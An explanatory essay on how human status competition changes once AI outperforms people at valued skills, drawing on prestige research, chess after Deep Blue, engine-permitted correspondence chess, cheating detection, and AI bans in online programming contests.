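# Human status competition after AI surpasses people at valued skills

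## What status competition is, and what a superior machine could change

Status is a person's rank in the esteem or deference of other people. Nobody can buy it directly, although money can buy things that help. Status competition is what people do to raise or keep that rank, such as training, studying, giving to charity in public, or angling for a better job title. Much of this competition is over skill, such as being the best hunter in a village or the strongest player in a chess club.

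Machines now outdo people at a growing number of such skills. In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in a six-game match. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest living players of the board game Go. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems of the ICPC World Finals, the leading university programming championship, where the best human team solved eleven. During 2025 and 2026 AI systems went from making minor contributions to research mathematics to settling problems that specialists had worked on for decades.

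After AI surpasses humans at a skill, people might stop competing over it, compete over something else, or compete harder for whatever status is left. Which of these they do depends a good deal on why they admired the skill.

### Prestige and dominance

People gain rank in two ways. Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, separated dominance, which rests on force or the threat of force, from prestige, which is deference that others give freely. Prestige goes to people whose skill or knowledge others admire or want to learn from. Control over something that others need belongs with dominance, because people give way to avoid a loss, as tenants do with a landlord.

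Henrich and Gil-White explain prestige as a result of how humans learn. A young hunter who copies the best hunter gains more than one who copies an average hunter. Copying works better at close range, so learners want time near the expert and offer praise, favours and deference in return. Once many learners do this, a newcomer can copy whoever already has a following. This shortcut helps because skill is often hard to judge directly. Where large game is scattered and conditions vary, for example, a hunter's catch depends on much besides ability.

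On this account, people defer partly to get access to a good teacher, so a machine that teaches better should reduce deference. But if people take the shortcut of deferring to whoever already has a following, a reputation can last after it stops being useful.

*Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019) reviewed the evidence that prestige tracks real skill and concluded that it is hard to say convincingly whether the link exists. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, hunters with a better reputation did better in tests of aim, bow strength and knowledge of animal calls, but not eyesight. Among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, knowledge of medicinal plants was not associated with prestige. But that study measured prestige by asking villagers to name important men, and 72% of the nominations went to holders of formal positions, so it measured office as much as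 admiration.

The distinction between dominance and prestige as routes to rank is better supported. In *Dominance in Humans*, Zeng, Cheng and Henrich point to accumulating evidence that dominance matters among people and works separately from prestige, though Henrich is reviewing a distinction of his own.

### How deep the desire for status goes

If the desire for status were a passing taste, machines might end it by removing the occasions for it. In *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) reviewed studies from psychology, sociology, economics, public health and other fields to find out whether the desire is fundamental. They define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that people give someone who seems useful to their own goals. Henrich and Gil-White call this prestige, and the review excludes studies of dominance.

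From earlier theories of motivation they took four criteria for calling a motive fundamental, derived nine predictions, and compared these with the published findings.

1. Satisfying the motive has to affect long-term well-being and health, beyond a passing mood. In studies of friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, people one standard deviation higher in status were on average about 0.45 standard deviations higher in well-being. When MBA students left business school for jobs, those whose standing rose became happier and those whose standing fell became less happy.
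2. It has to drive many kinds of behaviour. People give more to a common fund when others can see the gift. Participants whom experimenters had primed to want status overrated themselves on the skills their setting respected, and on no others. Across 208 studies, tasks that exposed people to the judgment of others raised the stress hormone cortisol more than three times as much as tasks that did not.
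3. It must not be a by-product of some other motive. The main rival is the need to belong, since some psychologists hold that people seek status in order to be liked. In every study that held social acceptance constant, status still predicted outcomes such as well-being and self-esteem.
4. It has to appear across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities. In a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, feeling respected went with well-being in every region.

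Anderson and colleagues concluded that the desire for status is fundamental, but the support is uneven. They call the cross-cultural research scant. Many of the studies use indirect measures of status, such as rank in a company or income relative to neighbours, that also bring power and money. Much of the evidence is correlational, although a few experiments did manipulate people's sense of their own standing.

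The review's conclusion is also about a motive, which can survive the loss of any particular activity. Someone can deeply want esteem and not care about chess at all. What earns esteem also varies from place to place. When asked how they try to win a supervisor's respect, people in the United States described displaying competence more, and warmth less, than Latin Americans did. The review therefore suggests that status competition as a whole is unlikely to vanish, but it doesn't show what people will compete over.

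Anderson and colleagues also raise two possibilities that they did not test. People with almost no chance of high status may come to want it less, as a kind of self-defence, and people who fail to win admiration may turn to intimidation instead. A machine that takes away a path to prestige could cause either response.

### Comparison and scarce places

People compare themselves with a limited group, usually neighbours, colleagues or friends, called a reference group. Anderson and colleagues collect studies from England, Denmark and the United States which found that people were more satisfied when they earned more than their neighbours. Losing a job also hurt people more when those around them had work.

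A program that beats every living chess player does not change how those players rank against each other. As long as people compare themselves with other people, being second to a machine need not feel like a drop in rank. By analogy, the unemployment findings suggest that people might be hurt less when their whole trade loses its value at once than when they lose their place alone. This inference draws on past labour markets and concerns only how people compare themselves with others, not the income they lose.

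Economists call things that stay scarce in this way positional goods. A positional good is one whose value to its owner depends on how much of it others have, or whose supply cannot grow with wealth. Suppose two houses are for sale on the most sought-after street in a town. The two households that bid the most will get them, even if every household's income doubles. High rank is also a positional good, because only one member of a group can come first. Competition for it is therefore zero-sum, since one person's gain in rank is another's loss. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, warns that the label "zero-sum" fits only roughly when supply is nearly fixed, as when the street has room for one more house. Competition can also be worse than zero-sum, as in a positional arms race, where all competitors spend more effort or money and end up in the ranks they started from.

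### Skills valued as performance and skills valued for their product

A better machine threatens skills valued as performance differently from skills valued for their product. People admire the first kind, such as sprinting or chess, because a human performs them. They reward the second kind, such as translation or medical diagnosis, because they need the result.

Running is a clear case of performance. In April 2026 a humanoid robot won a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds, against a human world record of 57:20, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026). In August a robot ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's 9.58. Three days later the robot record fell to 8.86, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026), though the robot that set it then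 hit a padded barrier and fell over.

On 26 April, in the same month as the robots' half-marathon, Sabastian Sawe won the London Marathon in 1:59:30, the first time under two hours in that race. World Athletics, the sport's governing body, named the run its Moment of the Year that November (*In his words*, World Athletics, 2026). One award from a body that exists to promote human running is weak evidence that the robots left his standing intact, but it fits a much older pattern. Horses and cars have long outrun people, and crowds still come to watch human races. Doubt about whether the achievement was really his own could hurt Sawe's standing, but a faster robot has no bearing on that doubt. Delayed Gratification's *A matter of time* discusses how much the run owed to technology and sports science, and the suspicion of doping in elite East African distance running.

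By contrast, a company that needs a contract translated into Spanish wants an accurate translation and doesn't care how much effort the translator put in. If a machine supplies an equally good text for less money, the company loses its reason to pay the translator and to defer to the translator's judgment.

It is less obvious whether people would lose esteem too. A 2008 study by von Rueden and colleagues, discussed by Jiménez and Mesoudi, examined a Tsimane village where hunting was becoming less important as outside influence grew. Villagers still respected good hunters more, but when the community met to settle disputes, formal schooling and fluent Spanish brought influence and hunting ability did not. The researchers suspect that the respect is left over from older values, in which case it may fade with the generation that holds them. The study covered one village at one time, so it cannot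 show that hunters once had the influence they now lack. It does show that people can be respected for a skill without gaining influence from it, so a profession that keeps its reputation may still have lost influence.

People value many skills both for what they produce and for the ability they show. Engineers may need a theorem, while other mathematicians admire the ingenuity of its proof. A machine could remove the first source of a mathematician's standing without affecting the second. Anderson and colleagues' definition of status includes usefulness, which fits the translator better than Sawe, because admiring him won't help most of his admirers run a faster marathon.

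### Three possible outcomes

Status competition may fade. The forum essay *We probably won't just play status games with each other after AGI* argues that AIs will join human social life as friends and rivals, and that people will alter their own minds until today's contests no longer interest them. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at almost any mental task.) One commenter adds that companions who made people feel deeply safe, loved and respected would remove most of the need for rank. Anderson and colleagues' findings on their third criterion count against part of the commenter's claim, because status mattered to well-being even among people who felt equally accepted. But the findings do not rule out that respect from an AI could satisfy a need for status that being liked by humans does not.

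If status competition is fading, fewer people should enter contests in the overtaken skill, practise it for hours or watch others do it, and no other activity should show a matching rise. Surveys should also find that well-being depends less on local rank than it used to.

Status competition could instead move to areas where being human matters. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that as machines meet more material needs, people will seek usefulness less and status more, and that verifiably human involvement will become a luxury, much as people already pay more for live theatre. Another commenter on the forum essay expects people to bar AIs from human contests, as sports bodies ban doping and separate competitors by weight. The commenter thinks Deep Blue never had high status, because winning impresses people only when the winner competes within the rules.

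In this case, entrants, money and admiration would probably leave tasks that machines do as well as people and move to those where rules exclude machines or buyers insist on a human. Within a profession, esteem might shift from carrying out the work to choosing which work is worth doing. The total effort people put into competing for status would stay roughly the same.

Finally, competition could become more zero-sum and take more time and money. A third commenter reasons that a much richer society soon runs out of other uses for extra wealth, whereas a contest for rank can absorb any amount. The signs would be people spending more hours and money with no change in who ranks where, prices of fixed-supply goods rising faster than other prices, and the same jobs requiring longer qualifications. Rising effort alone would be weak evidence, because people also practise harder at things they enjoy.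 If prestige became harder to earn, more people might also seek dominance by threatening others or controlling what they need.

The forum arguments are conjecture, and the answer may differ between skills and between societies. An activity may grow or shrink for unrelated reasons after a machine surpasses people at it, so a comparison with similar activities that no machine has entered is better evidence than a before-and-after count. If an activity continues, that is evidence against competition fading there, but not evidence that competition has moved elsewhere.

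Competition moving and competition becoming more zero-sum are the hardest pair to tell apart, because in both cases people start competing somewhere new. The difference is whether the new field can absorb them. Competition has moved when, for example, a translator takes up pottery and earns a reputation among potters. But if ten thousand translators apply for the same hundred museum posts, they make the contest for those posts more zero-sum and worse for everyone in it.

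## Contests that exclude the machine: chess since 1997

Chess has the longest record of what people do after a machine beats the best of them at something they admire. Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996 but won the 1997 rematch 3½–2½, after the two were tied going into the sixth and final game. Shopify's founder Tobi Lütke recalls in Quartz's *Why the chess community actually grew when computers learned to play* that ordinary computers could compete with grandmasters within a couple of years. Nobody can now beat a good chess program running on a phone.

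People still compete to be world chess champion. On 5 December 2026, Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan led the defending champion, Gukesh Dommaraju of India, by two points with five of their fourteen games left, according to ChessBase's *World Championship Game 9* (2026).

### How a human ranking survives a stronger machine

The ranking that grandmasters care about depends on people choosing to keep a ban on engines. The International Chess Federation, FIDE, treats help from an engine during a game as cheating, so a tournament compares what players can do unaided, unless someone evades the ban. In *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) compared the same players in conventional tournaments, in "centaur" tournaments, where each player may consult an engine, and in engine tournaments. They found that the players' traditional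 abilities became obsolete once engines were introduced. The New Atlantis likewise reports that the humans in the best centaur teams are not always very good at ordinary chess.

Ratings leave the engine out too. A player's Elo rating goes up after a win and down after a loss, by more when the result is a surprise. In the common form of the system, player A's expected score against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

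where R is a rating, a win counts 1 and a draw ½. Equal players each expect 0.5, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent expects about 0.91. Only the difference between the two ratings matters. An engine changes nobody's number, because it plays no official games.

Sponsors and spectators reward the human winner. When FIDE invited cities to bid for the 2026 title match, it estimated the total cost at $8.5 million and required a prize fund of at least $2.5 million. The software company Salesforce became the title sponsor, according to the press release in ChessBase's *Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match 2026* (2026).

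The world chess champion is not always the best human player. Gukesh came into the title match ranked 26th in the world, the lowest of any title contestant since rankings began in 1971, according to Defector's *It's Time To Find Out If Gukesh Dommaraju Is Still A Champion* (2026). A champion keeps the title until a challenger wins it in a match. Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the strongest player in history, gave it up because he no longer wanted to play for it. If people can honour a champion ranked below 25 other players, it is less surprising that they can honour one who is weaker than a chess program on a phone.

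### Players, prize money and viewers

Participation has grown a great deal, although the early figures are unreliable. Lütke cites FIDE data in which the number of active professional players nearly doubled between 2009 and 2014 and open tournaments increased by 37%. "Professional" looks like a mistake, since most people on FIDE's rating list are amateurs. FIDE also lowered the minimum rating for the list in those years, so some of the increase comes from weaker players who would not have been listed before. Growth also began before Deep Blue. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, use tournament records from 1970 to 2000 and note that the numbers of players and games rise towards the end, partly because chess was getting more popular and partly because the records got better.

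The online figures are much larger. Chess.com, the biggest site, reported having more than 252 million members at the end of March 2026 (*The Board Report*, 2026). It averaged 9.7 million daily users that quarter, up 17.7% from a year earlier, or about one account in 26. Users played 2.6 billion games in those three months, roughly 29 million a day.

These numbers measure play, and people play chess for fun as well as for standing. They are also a poor measure of admiration for the professionals. According to the same report, people watched 3.9 million hours of broadcasts, or about sixteen seconds a day for each daily user. Readership of the site's news fell by 61.8% in the same year that play rose. So most of the boom is ordinary people playing each other, each with a rating that ranks them among other humans.

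By contrast, prize money at the top has fallen after inflation. Newsday's *Chess foes need each other's skills* reported at the time that Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for $3 million in 1990. In 1995, for Kasparov's last title defence before Deep Blue beat him, the organisers announced $1.5 million and then kept a tenth for costs, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). Front Office Sports' *In Chess' Fight For Attention* covers the 2023 match, which offered $2.2 million, and World Chess confirms $2.5 million for 2026. The table converts these sums to October 2026 prices, using the Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index and the historical series that US Inflation Calculator reproduces.

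| Title match | Prize fund at the time | In October 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1990, Kasparov v Karpov | $3.0 million | $7.6 million |
| 1995, Kasparov v Anand | $1.35 million | $3.0 million |
| 2023, Ding v Nepomniachtchi | $2.2 million | $2.4 million |
| 2026, Gukesh v Sindarov | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |

After inflation, the 2026 title match's prize fund is worth a third of the 1990 fund. Nearly all of the fall came before Deep Blue's victory in 1997, so that defeat explains little of it at most. From 1995 to 2026 the real value dropped by about 16%. The 1990 fund was also exceptionally large. *Bobby Fischer's unparalleled achievement*, published by Chessdom, ranks it first after adjusting for inflation, though it uses prices from an earlier year. The title match now makes up a smaller share of what top players can win. The 2026 Candidates Tournament, which chose Gukesh's challenger,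 had a minimum fund of one million euros, a record for that event according to FIDE.

Engines have championships of their own. In August 2018 Chess.com had two dozen of them play around the clock on its servers, with a final of two hundred games and a live broadcast that showed each program's calculations. The New Atlantis describes the engines playing their next tournaments that November, while the chess world watched Carlsen defend his title in London. Eckl's *Engaging fans in "boring" sports* gives a peak of around 600,000 simultaneous viewers for two recent human title matches, the most for any chess tournaments up to then. Comparable figures for engine events are hard to find. Chess.com's report names about a dozen events and campaigns from early 2026, none of them a contest between engines.

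Front Office Sports, however, wrote in 2023 that the classical championship went largely unnoticed, and IANS's *Quietly flows in World Championship clash as Gukesh defends title against Sindarov* (2026) reported that the latest match was arriving with little fanfare. Both accounts and Eckl's can be right, because 600,000 viewers is a record for chess but still small compared with the site's membership.

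### What engines changed inside the contest

Players cannot use engines during a game, so they use them beforehand. Elite players run engines day and night, compare the evaluations and memorise the results. Eckl says that grandmasters commonly learn the first 15 to 20 moves of their openings, including sidelines. One top-ten player told Chess.com's chief executive, Erik Allebest, that he isn't really playing until move 20, and that he slows down on purpose to avoid looking reckless.

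Preparing with engines resembles a positional arms race. Judit Polgár, once the eighth-ranked player in the world, told The New Atlantis that by the early 2000s anyone who did not consult an engine was going to fall behind. Gukesh left the 2026 Grand Chess Tour to get more time for training. But nobody seems to have measured preparation hours before and after engines, and engines also made preparation easier, since a teenager with a laptop can now check an opening that once needed a team of analysts.

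The new work also changed some players' ranks. Polgár found engines a struggle because she was a creative player and they kept showing that her ideas were not necessarily good. Players good at memorising and checking presumably gained at the expense of players like her. Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, then ranked sixth, described the opposite danger, that a player who gets used to looking at computer lines may find that his own brain "will not switch on" during a game.

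Fans mostly complain about draws. If both players know the best replies, the opening leaves them level, and most experts believe perfect play leads to a draw. In their 2018 world championship match, Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana drew all twelve classical (slow) games. In *AI-powered mechanisms as judges*, Anbarci and Ismail count ties in nine of fifty world championships (18%), but in 42% of those held in the past two decades.

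They also used the engine Stockfish to add up how much worse each move was than the best available, measured in pawns. Kasparov and Karpov each lost the equivalent of nearly four pawns a game in their tied 1987 match, while Carlsen and Caruana each lost about 2.3. Part of that improvement may come from quiet draws, which offer fewer chances to go wrong.

Engines are probably only part of the story:

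- The tied matches from 2006 onwards were half as long as the one in 1987, and a short match is likelier to end level.
- Thirteen of the eighteen games in 1995 were draws, before any computer had won a match against a champion. In the first nine games of the 2026 match, going by ChessBase's account of the score, there were seven. The two proportions are 72% and 78%.
- The data scientist Randy Olsen, whose analysis The New Atlantis cites, found that draws had become up to three times as frequent since 1850 but had declined slightly since about 1990, just as engines were getting strong.

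Organisers have tried to get players to play for a win anyway. The 2026 Candidates barred players from agreeing a draw before move 40. In the title match each classical win pays $200,000, and the players split the rest of the fund equally. Most events settle ties with faster games, and some end in "Armageddon", in which White gets more time but Black wins if the game is drawn.

Anbarci and Ismail think fast tiebreaks lower the quality of play, and would break ties in favor of the player whose moves were closer to a chess engine's choices. Their example is the 2022 US women's championship, where Irina Krush made an illegal move under time pressure in the Armageddon game and lost the title to Jennifer Yu, although Stockfish rated Krush's play as clearly better across the tournament. Their proposal would use an engine to decide human contests and reward players for playing like one, which is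 odd when these contests exist because people prefer to watch humans.

A more popular remedy is to give players less time to think. A classical game can last all day, while rapid chess gives each player about fifteen minutes and blitz three to five. The grandmaster Eric Hansen says almost any opening works in blitz, so preparation counts for less. Defector reports that short formats now take up much of the elite calendar. Allebest has a commercial interest in them because they suit his platform. Even so, Eckl considers the classical title vastly more prestigious than the faster ones.

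Freestyle chess is designed to make preparation less useful. Bobby Fischer, the champion of the early 1970s, proposed shuffling the pieces on the back row before each game, with the bishops on opposite colours and the king between the rooks. That leaves 960 starting positions, too many for anyone to memorise openings for, so grandmasters have to think from the first move and sometimes blunder by the third. Many of them like the format because it spares them hours of study, but amateurs seem less keen. FIDE has agreed to hold an official Freestyle world championship with a prize fund of $50,000, a fiftieth of the one in Geneva. This suggests that it takes much longer for people to value winning a new contest than it does to invent one.

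Streaming has drawn more people and money into chess. Some players now earn more from online audiences than from tournaments, according to Prospect's *How content creation took over chess* (2024). Qiyu Zhou, a former youth world champion, trained at least six hours a day until she was 18. She began streaming around 2020 and gave up professional chess for it. She says losing is now less of a big deal.

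Levy Rozman, whose YouTube channel was the first on chess to pass five million subscribers, is an International Master, one title below grandmaster. Hundreds of players are stronger than he is, but most of them are far less well known. Some status competition in chess has moved to online audiences, where humour and storytelling matter as much as playing strength. Status is still scarce there, because a few channels hold most of the subscribers. YouTube and Twitch probably contributed more to this shift than Deep Blue did.

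### Chess computers as training partners

Gaessler and Piezunka asked whether machines made people better at chess. Players need strong opponents to improve, but such opponents are scarce. The first commercial chess computer went on sale in the West in 1977. A Western trade embargo and the lack of any domestic model kept such machines out of the Soviet Union until about 1989. The researchers could therefore compare a period when nobody had access, one when only Western Europeans did, and one when Soviet players did too. Their data cover about 20,000 players and more than 500,000 tournament games between 1970 and 2000.

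One study compared how results changed over time for chess players in the West and players elsewhere, allowing for age and general trends. Access to chess computers raised a player's rating by about eleven Elo points, which lifts the expected score against a previously equal opponent from 0.5 to about 0.516. The two groups' ratings moved together before 1977, separated while only the West had chess computers, and converged again after 1989.

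The data show where players lived, not who owned a machine, so another difference between the two regions in the 1980s could have caused the gap. Two further results make that less likely. The gains went to players weaker than the best computer on sale that year, and a general Western advantage would not depend on how strong that computer was. Players in countries with few chess events also gained more than players with plenty of human opponents. A third result is weaker evidence because it is not statistically significant. Early machines were better practice for a human playing White, and Western players' moves improved more with White than with Black.

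The field became more even because weaker and more isolated players gained most. Among players active throughout the 1980s, the spread of ratings widened less in the West than in the Soviet Union. A more even field makes contests for each rank closer, so a machine can make human competition harder even if it never enters a tournament.

The computers of that period rarely made the careless mistakes that tired humans make. As a result, players with access to them for training were worse at punishing an opponent's blunders, which is a large part of winning against people.

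The study also bears on the theory that people defer to experts in order to learn from them. Players with access to chess computers entered fewer tournaments, presumably because they could practice at home, which suggests they had less need of strong human players. Gaessler and Piezunka did not measure esteem, but the crowds for Carlsen and Gukesh show that people still admired star players long after every learner could own a stronger computer opponent. Either people keep deferring to experts after they no longer need to learn from them, or fans admire champions for reasons that have little to do with learning.

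### Competing explanations for the boom

In his essay, Lütke attributes the growth of chess to people appreciating human players more after seeing computers master the game. The timing fits this explanation poorly, because Deep Blue won in 1997 and the steepest growth began more than twenty years later.

Three other causes fit the dates better. The internet lets anyone find an opponent of equal strength in seconds, and people could not play billions of games a quarter without it. The pandemic kept people indoors from the spring of 2020. That October, Netflix released *The Queen's Gambit*, a hit series about a chess prodigy. Eckl credits better broadcasting with part of the boom but acknowledges that the pandemic and the series helped a lot.

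The pandemic and the series cannot directly explain all of the later growth. Chess.com reached 100 million members in December 2022 and 250 million a little over three years later, according to *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members*. Three in five members therefore joined after the lockdowns and at least two years after the series came out. They may have joined because friends were already playing, in which case the pandemic and the series still contributed indirectly.

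Strong engines reached every country at about the same time, but enthusiasm for chess rose in particular places around particular players, which also suggests that engines were not the main cause. Chess became popular in Norway as Carlsen climbed the rankings. In India, a crowd mobbed Gukesh at Chennai airport after he won the title in 2024.

Engines also help viewers, most of whom cannot tell who is winning a grandmaster game. Broadcasts now show an evaluation bar, a strip beside the board that displays the engine's assessment of the position. Steinar Gunderson, who ran a popular site with live analysis of Carlsen's games, told The New Atlantis that televised chess in Norway needed both Carlsen and the computer, because without the analysis "the drama wouldn't be there in the same way".

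The safest conclusion is that losing to machines did not stop chess from growing. Whether chess would have grown more or less without strong engines is unknown, and few comparable board games still lack them.

### Where the sporting comparison stops

People who expect human contests to survive AI often point to running, which still drew crowds after cars arrived. Lütke makes the same argument for chess. He says that people value a performance for the years of training behind it and the human limits it pushes against, and that they still go to concerts although they can hear every song on a phone.

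The comparison holds for the part he cares about, but chess players also train with engines, and spectators use them to see where a player went wrong, whereas cars have no such role in sprinting. Viewers at home can see at once when Carlsen has missed the best move, and professionals complain about being second-guessed by people who could never have found it themselves. Chess kept its audience despite this scrutiny, which makes it, if anything, a stronger example than running.

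People also used to take skill at chess, unlike skill at sprinting, as a sign of general intelligence. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon wrote that a chess-playing machine would force people either to admit that machines could think or to narrow what they meant by thinking. Many narrowed it, and chess may have lost some of its standing as proof of a great mind. Membership figures would not show such a loss, since people can enjoy a game and admire its champions without believing that the champions are wiser than anyone else.

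The larger limit of the chess example is that a grandmaster's standing never depended on useful output. When engines began to produce better moves for free, grandmasters lost no customers, whereas translators' customers can switch to machines and do. Chess had also supported very few people to begin with, so there was little employment to lose. Its survival is good evidence about skills that people value as performance, but almost no evidence about other skills.

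Teaching is one part of the chess economy that does sell a useful result. Sherwood News reports that the best players often charge more than $100 an hour for lessons. Chess.com, which takes in $100 million or more a year according to the same article, now offers automated coaches, and a million people were using the newest ones by the spring of 2026. If engines take paid work from grandmasters, lesson prices should fall before the prize funds of title matches do.

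## Contests and tests that cannot keep the machine out

Chess players can ignore engines because arbiters keep engines away from the board. Where nobody can keep machines out, a strong machine makes the ranking less reliable. People admire a winner because they take the result as a signal of an ability they cannot see. If a machine may have produced the result, they can infer much less about the person.

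### How a few cheats devalue a top score

Suppose 10,000 people enter an online test and 100 of them are good enough to reach the top mark. Some of the other 9,900 use a machine that always reaches it. If 0.5% of them do, about 50 false top scores join the 100 real ones, and 67% of top scorers are genuine. If 5% do, there are 495 false top scores and the genuine share falls to 17%. With N entrants, of whom g have the ability and a fraction c of the rest cheat, the genuine share is

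g / (g + c(N − g)).

In the second case, 95% of the weaker entrants played fair, but a top scorer is still about five times as likely to have cheated as not. The problem is worst for rare abilities. If only ten people could reach the top mark without cheating, and 0.5% of the rest cheated, 17% of the top scorers would be honest. Those honest scorers lose standing even though nobody has surpassed them in ability.

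The example assumes that observers know nothing else about the entrants. An employer who has already worked with one of them can ignore the score.

A machine can also spoil a ranking without any cheating. If everyone is allowed to use it, their results become too similar to tell apart.

### Correspondence chess, where engines are legal

In correspondence chess, opponents send each other moves over months or years, formerly by post and now through a server. Nobody can check what a player does at home, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets players use engines.

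Seventeen players contested the 32nd World Correspondence Chess Championship final, which ran from June 2020 to October 2022. Of their 136 games, 119 were draws. Steffen Bock lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. The other 16 players' games against each other produced 116 draws and four wins. A contributor to the forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* ran a couple of Bock's losses through Stockfish and found the final positions even, so some of his losses may have had little to do with how he played.

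Jon Edwards took the title on tiebreak with two wins and fourteen draws. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) credits "considerable fortune" and says one of the two wins came from a clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses, and Edwards had won an event in 1996 with nine more.

Edwards used to win by out-researching his opponents. Against Evgeny Lobanov, the Russian correspondence champion, he prepared a bishop move that seemed to lose a piece. He came up with the idea himself and confirmed it with an engine. Then engines built on neural networks arrived, and most players can now afford one, along with databases of millions of games and tables that give perfect play once seven or fewer pieces remain.

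Edwards thinks the main hope left for humans may be to manoeuvre slowly in a locked position with a plan too long for an engine to foresee. He tried this in a game in the 32nd final, and by his count it took 37 moves to induce his opponent to push one pawn a single square. The next step would have needed more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, long enough for a player to claim a draw. Edwards tried something else, and the game was drawn after 119 moves.

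The 33rd final produced 126 draws and ten wins. Tani (2025) told the federation's congress in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that all ten wins resulted from the death of one competitor, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov. The ten players who won those games share the world title. The other six drew all their games, including those with Dronov, and presumably missed the title because they had finished playing him before he died.

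The federation could not find 17 qualified players willing to take part in the 34th final, which started with 15. By August 2026 they had finished 54% of the games, "unfortunately all in draws", Tani wrote in the next *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026). The 35th final will start in 2027 if enough people want to play.

People still enter the lower levels of competition. The championship's preliminary round grew from 180 players in 2025 to 221 in 2026, while entries to the tournaments in which players qualify for titles fell by 8% in 2025, to 1,000. In *ICCF Services Director's Report to Congress*, Lockwood (2025) estimates that the whole field has no more than a few thousand people worldwide, and complains that the federation's website looks old beside those of its commercial rivals. Some players would have left for Chess.com even if engines had never improved.

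Titles have become more common too. The federation awarded 841 in the fourteen months to May 2026, up from 462 in the previous twelve (Frerichs, 2026, *Report of the Qualifications Commissioner to the ICCF Congress 2026*). The number of new Senior International Masters, one rank below grandmaster, rose from 21 to 119. The federation had recently introduced a new rating system and voted on how it awards titles, which may explain much of the rise. Still, a title impresses people less when many more players hold it. Lockwood warned that the federation could no longer depend on "official titles" to attract and keep players.

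The federation has tried several repairs:

- **Predicting the opponent.** In 2024 it approved an optional tiebreak that gives points for guessing the other player's moves. Its proposers argued in *Prediction Criterion System* (2024) that draws often made it impossible to rank the players in a final table, and that the new rule would bring back a human factor. Under ICCF's *Prediction Criterion System* rules for one memorial tournament, players must enter at least one predicted reply, with their own answer to it, on every move from 11 to 40. But if an opponent is following an engine, the obvious way to predict the next move is to run the same engine.
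- **Lopsided openings.** A test event in late 2025 started games from preset openings like those in engine tournaments, according to the forum thread begun by Uski (2025), *ICCF tries to value draws*. One participant was pleased to be in a tournament where, he reckoned, 99% of the games would not be draws. Decisive games don't guarantee a clear ranking, though. If the opening favours White enough, White wins whoever is playing.
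- **Games of players who die.** The 2025 congress changed how the federation settles these, as skscr.cz's *Hlavni zavery Kongresu ICCF 2025* (2025) reports. The same congress banned players from holding accounts under two names, and gave offenders until 21 November to confess.

Edwards expects accountants, doctors and lawyers to come under the same stress within a decade. His comparison applies better to how they compete with one another than to how useful they are. If seventeen accountants all file a perfect tax return, the clients are all well served, but nobody can say which accountant is the best.

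### Suspicion and detection in chess

Ordinary chess tournaments ban engines, and the ban mostly works, but suspicion of cheating can damage a player's standing even without proof. In September 2022 Magnus Carlsen lost to Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American, at the Sinquefield Cup in St Louis, and withdrew the next day. Niemann admitted using engines in online games at 12 and 16, but denied ever cheating in person. Carlsen later said he believed Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than he had admitted.

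Chess.com then reported that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, but it found no direct evidence that he had cheated over the board. Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for $100 million. They settled in August 2023, and Carlsen acknowledged that there was no determinative evidence of cheating in their game. FIDE later fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason. Nobody has shown that an engine helped Niemann win in St Louis, yet for months people discussed the win mainly as a possible fraud.

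The usual statistical test compares a chess player's moves with an engine's choices. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist, checks whether the level of agreement is plausible for someone with the player's rating. *FAIR* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly about programming contests, describes how chess organisers use such results as a reason for human experts to review the games.

Experts are necessary because honest players far outnumber cheats. In the earlier example, when 0.5% of weaker entrants cheat, about 50 of the 10,000 people are cheats. A detector that caught them all but wrongly flagged 1% of honest entrants would also flag about 100 innocent people, so two in three of those flagged would be innocent. Pan and colleagues note that Go federations insist on reviewing each game individually even at "99% certainty". A stricter threshold protects the innocent but misses careful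 cheats, and a grandmaster who consults an engine once or twice in a game leaves very little statistical evidence.

Preventing access is more reliable. The FIDE Arbiters' Commission added new anti-cheating guidelines to its manual in September 2018, and top events ban phones and search players. After Niemann's win, the organisers in St Louis also delayed their broadcast by fifteen minutes so that an accomplice watching from outside could not send back an engine's move in time. These measures all require the players to be in one building.

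### Programming contests on the internet

Codeforces, the most influential site for programming contests, rates contestants much as chess does. Most compete from home. They get about five problems and two hours to solve them, and a server tests each program as soon as they submit it. In September 2024, just after OpenAI's o1 model outperformed 93% of human participants in simulated contests, Codeforces banned contestants from using AI to work out solutions. They may still use it to translate a problem or complete a line of code. The Decoder expected the ban to be hard to enforce because the site relies mainly on its users' integrity.

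Pan and colleagues interviewed 37 contestants, problem setters, coaches and platform staff, surveyed 207 contestants, and analysed logs from 336 rated Codeforces contests held between 2022 and 2025. Of those surveyed, 89% agreed that using AI in a contest is essentially cheating, but only about 61% trusted organisers to enforce the rules fairly. The respondents were volunteers answering questions about misconduct, so they probably made their own behaviour sound better than it was. A volunteer group later flagged one interviewee who had denounced AI cheating. The contestant admitted borrowing ideas from classmates in a computer lab, denied using AI, called the label "unlucky but reasonable", and opened a new account.

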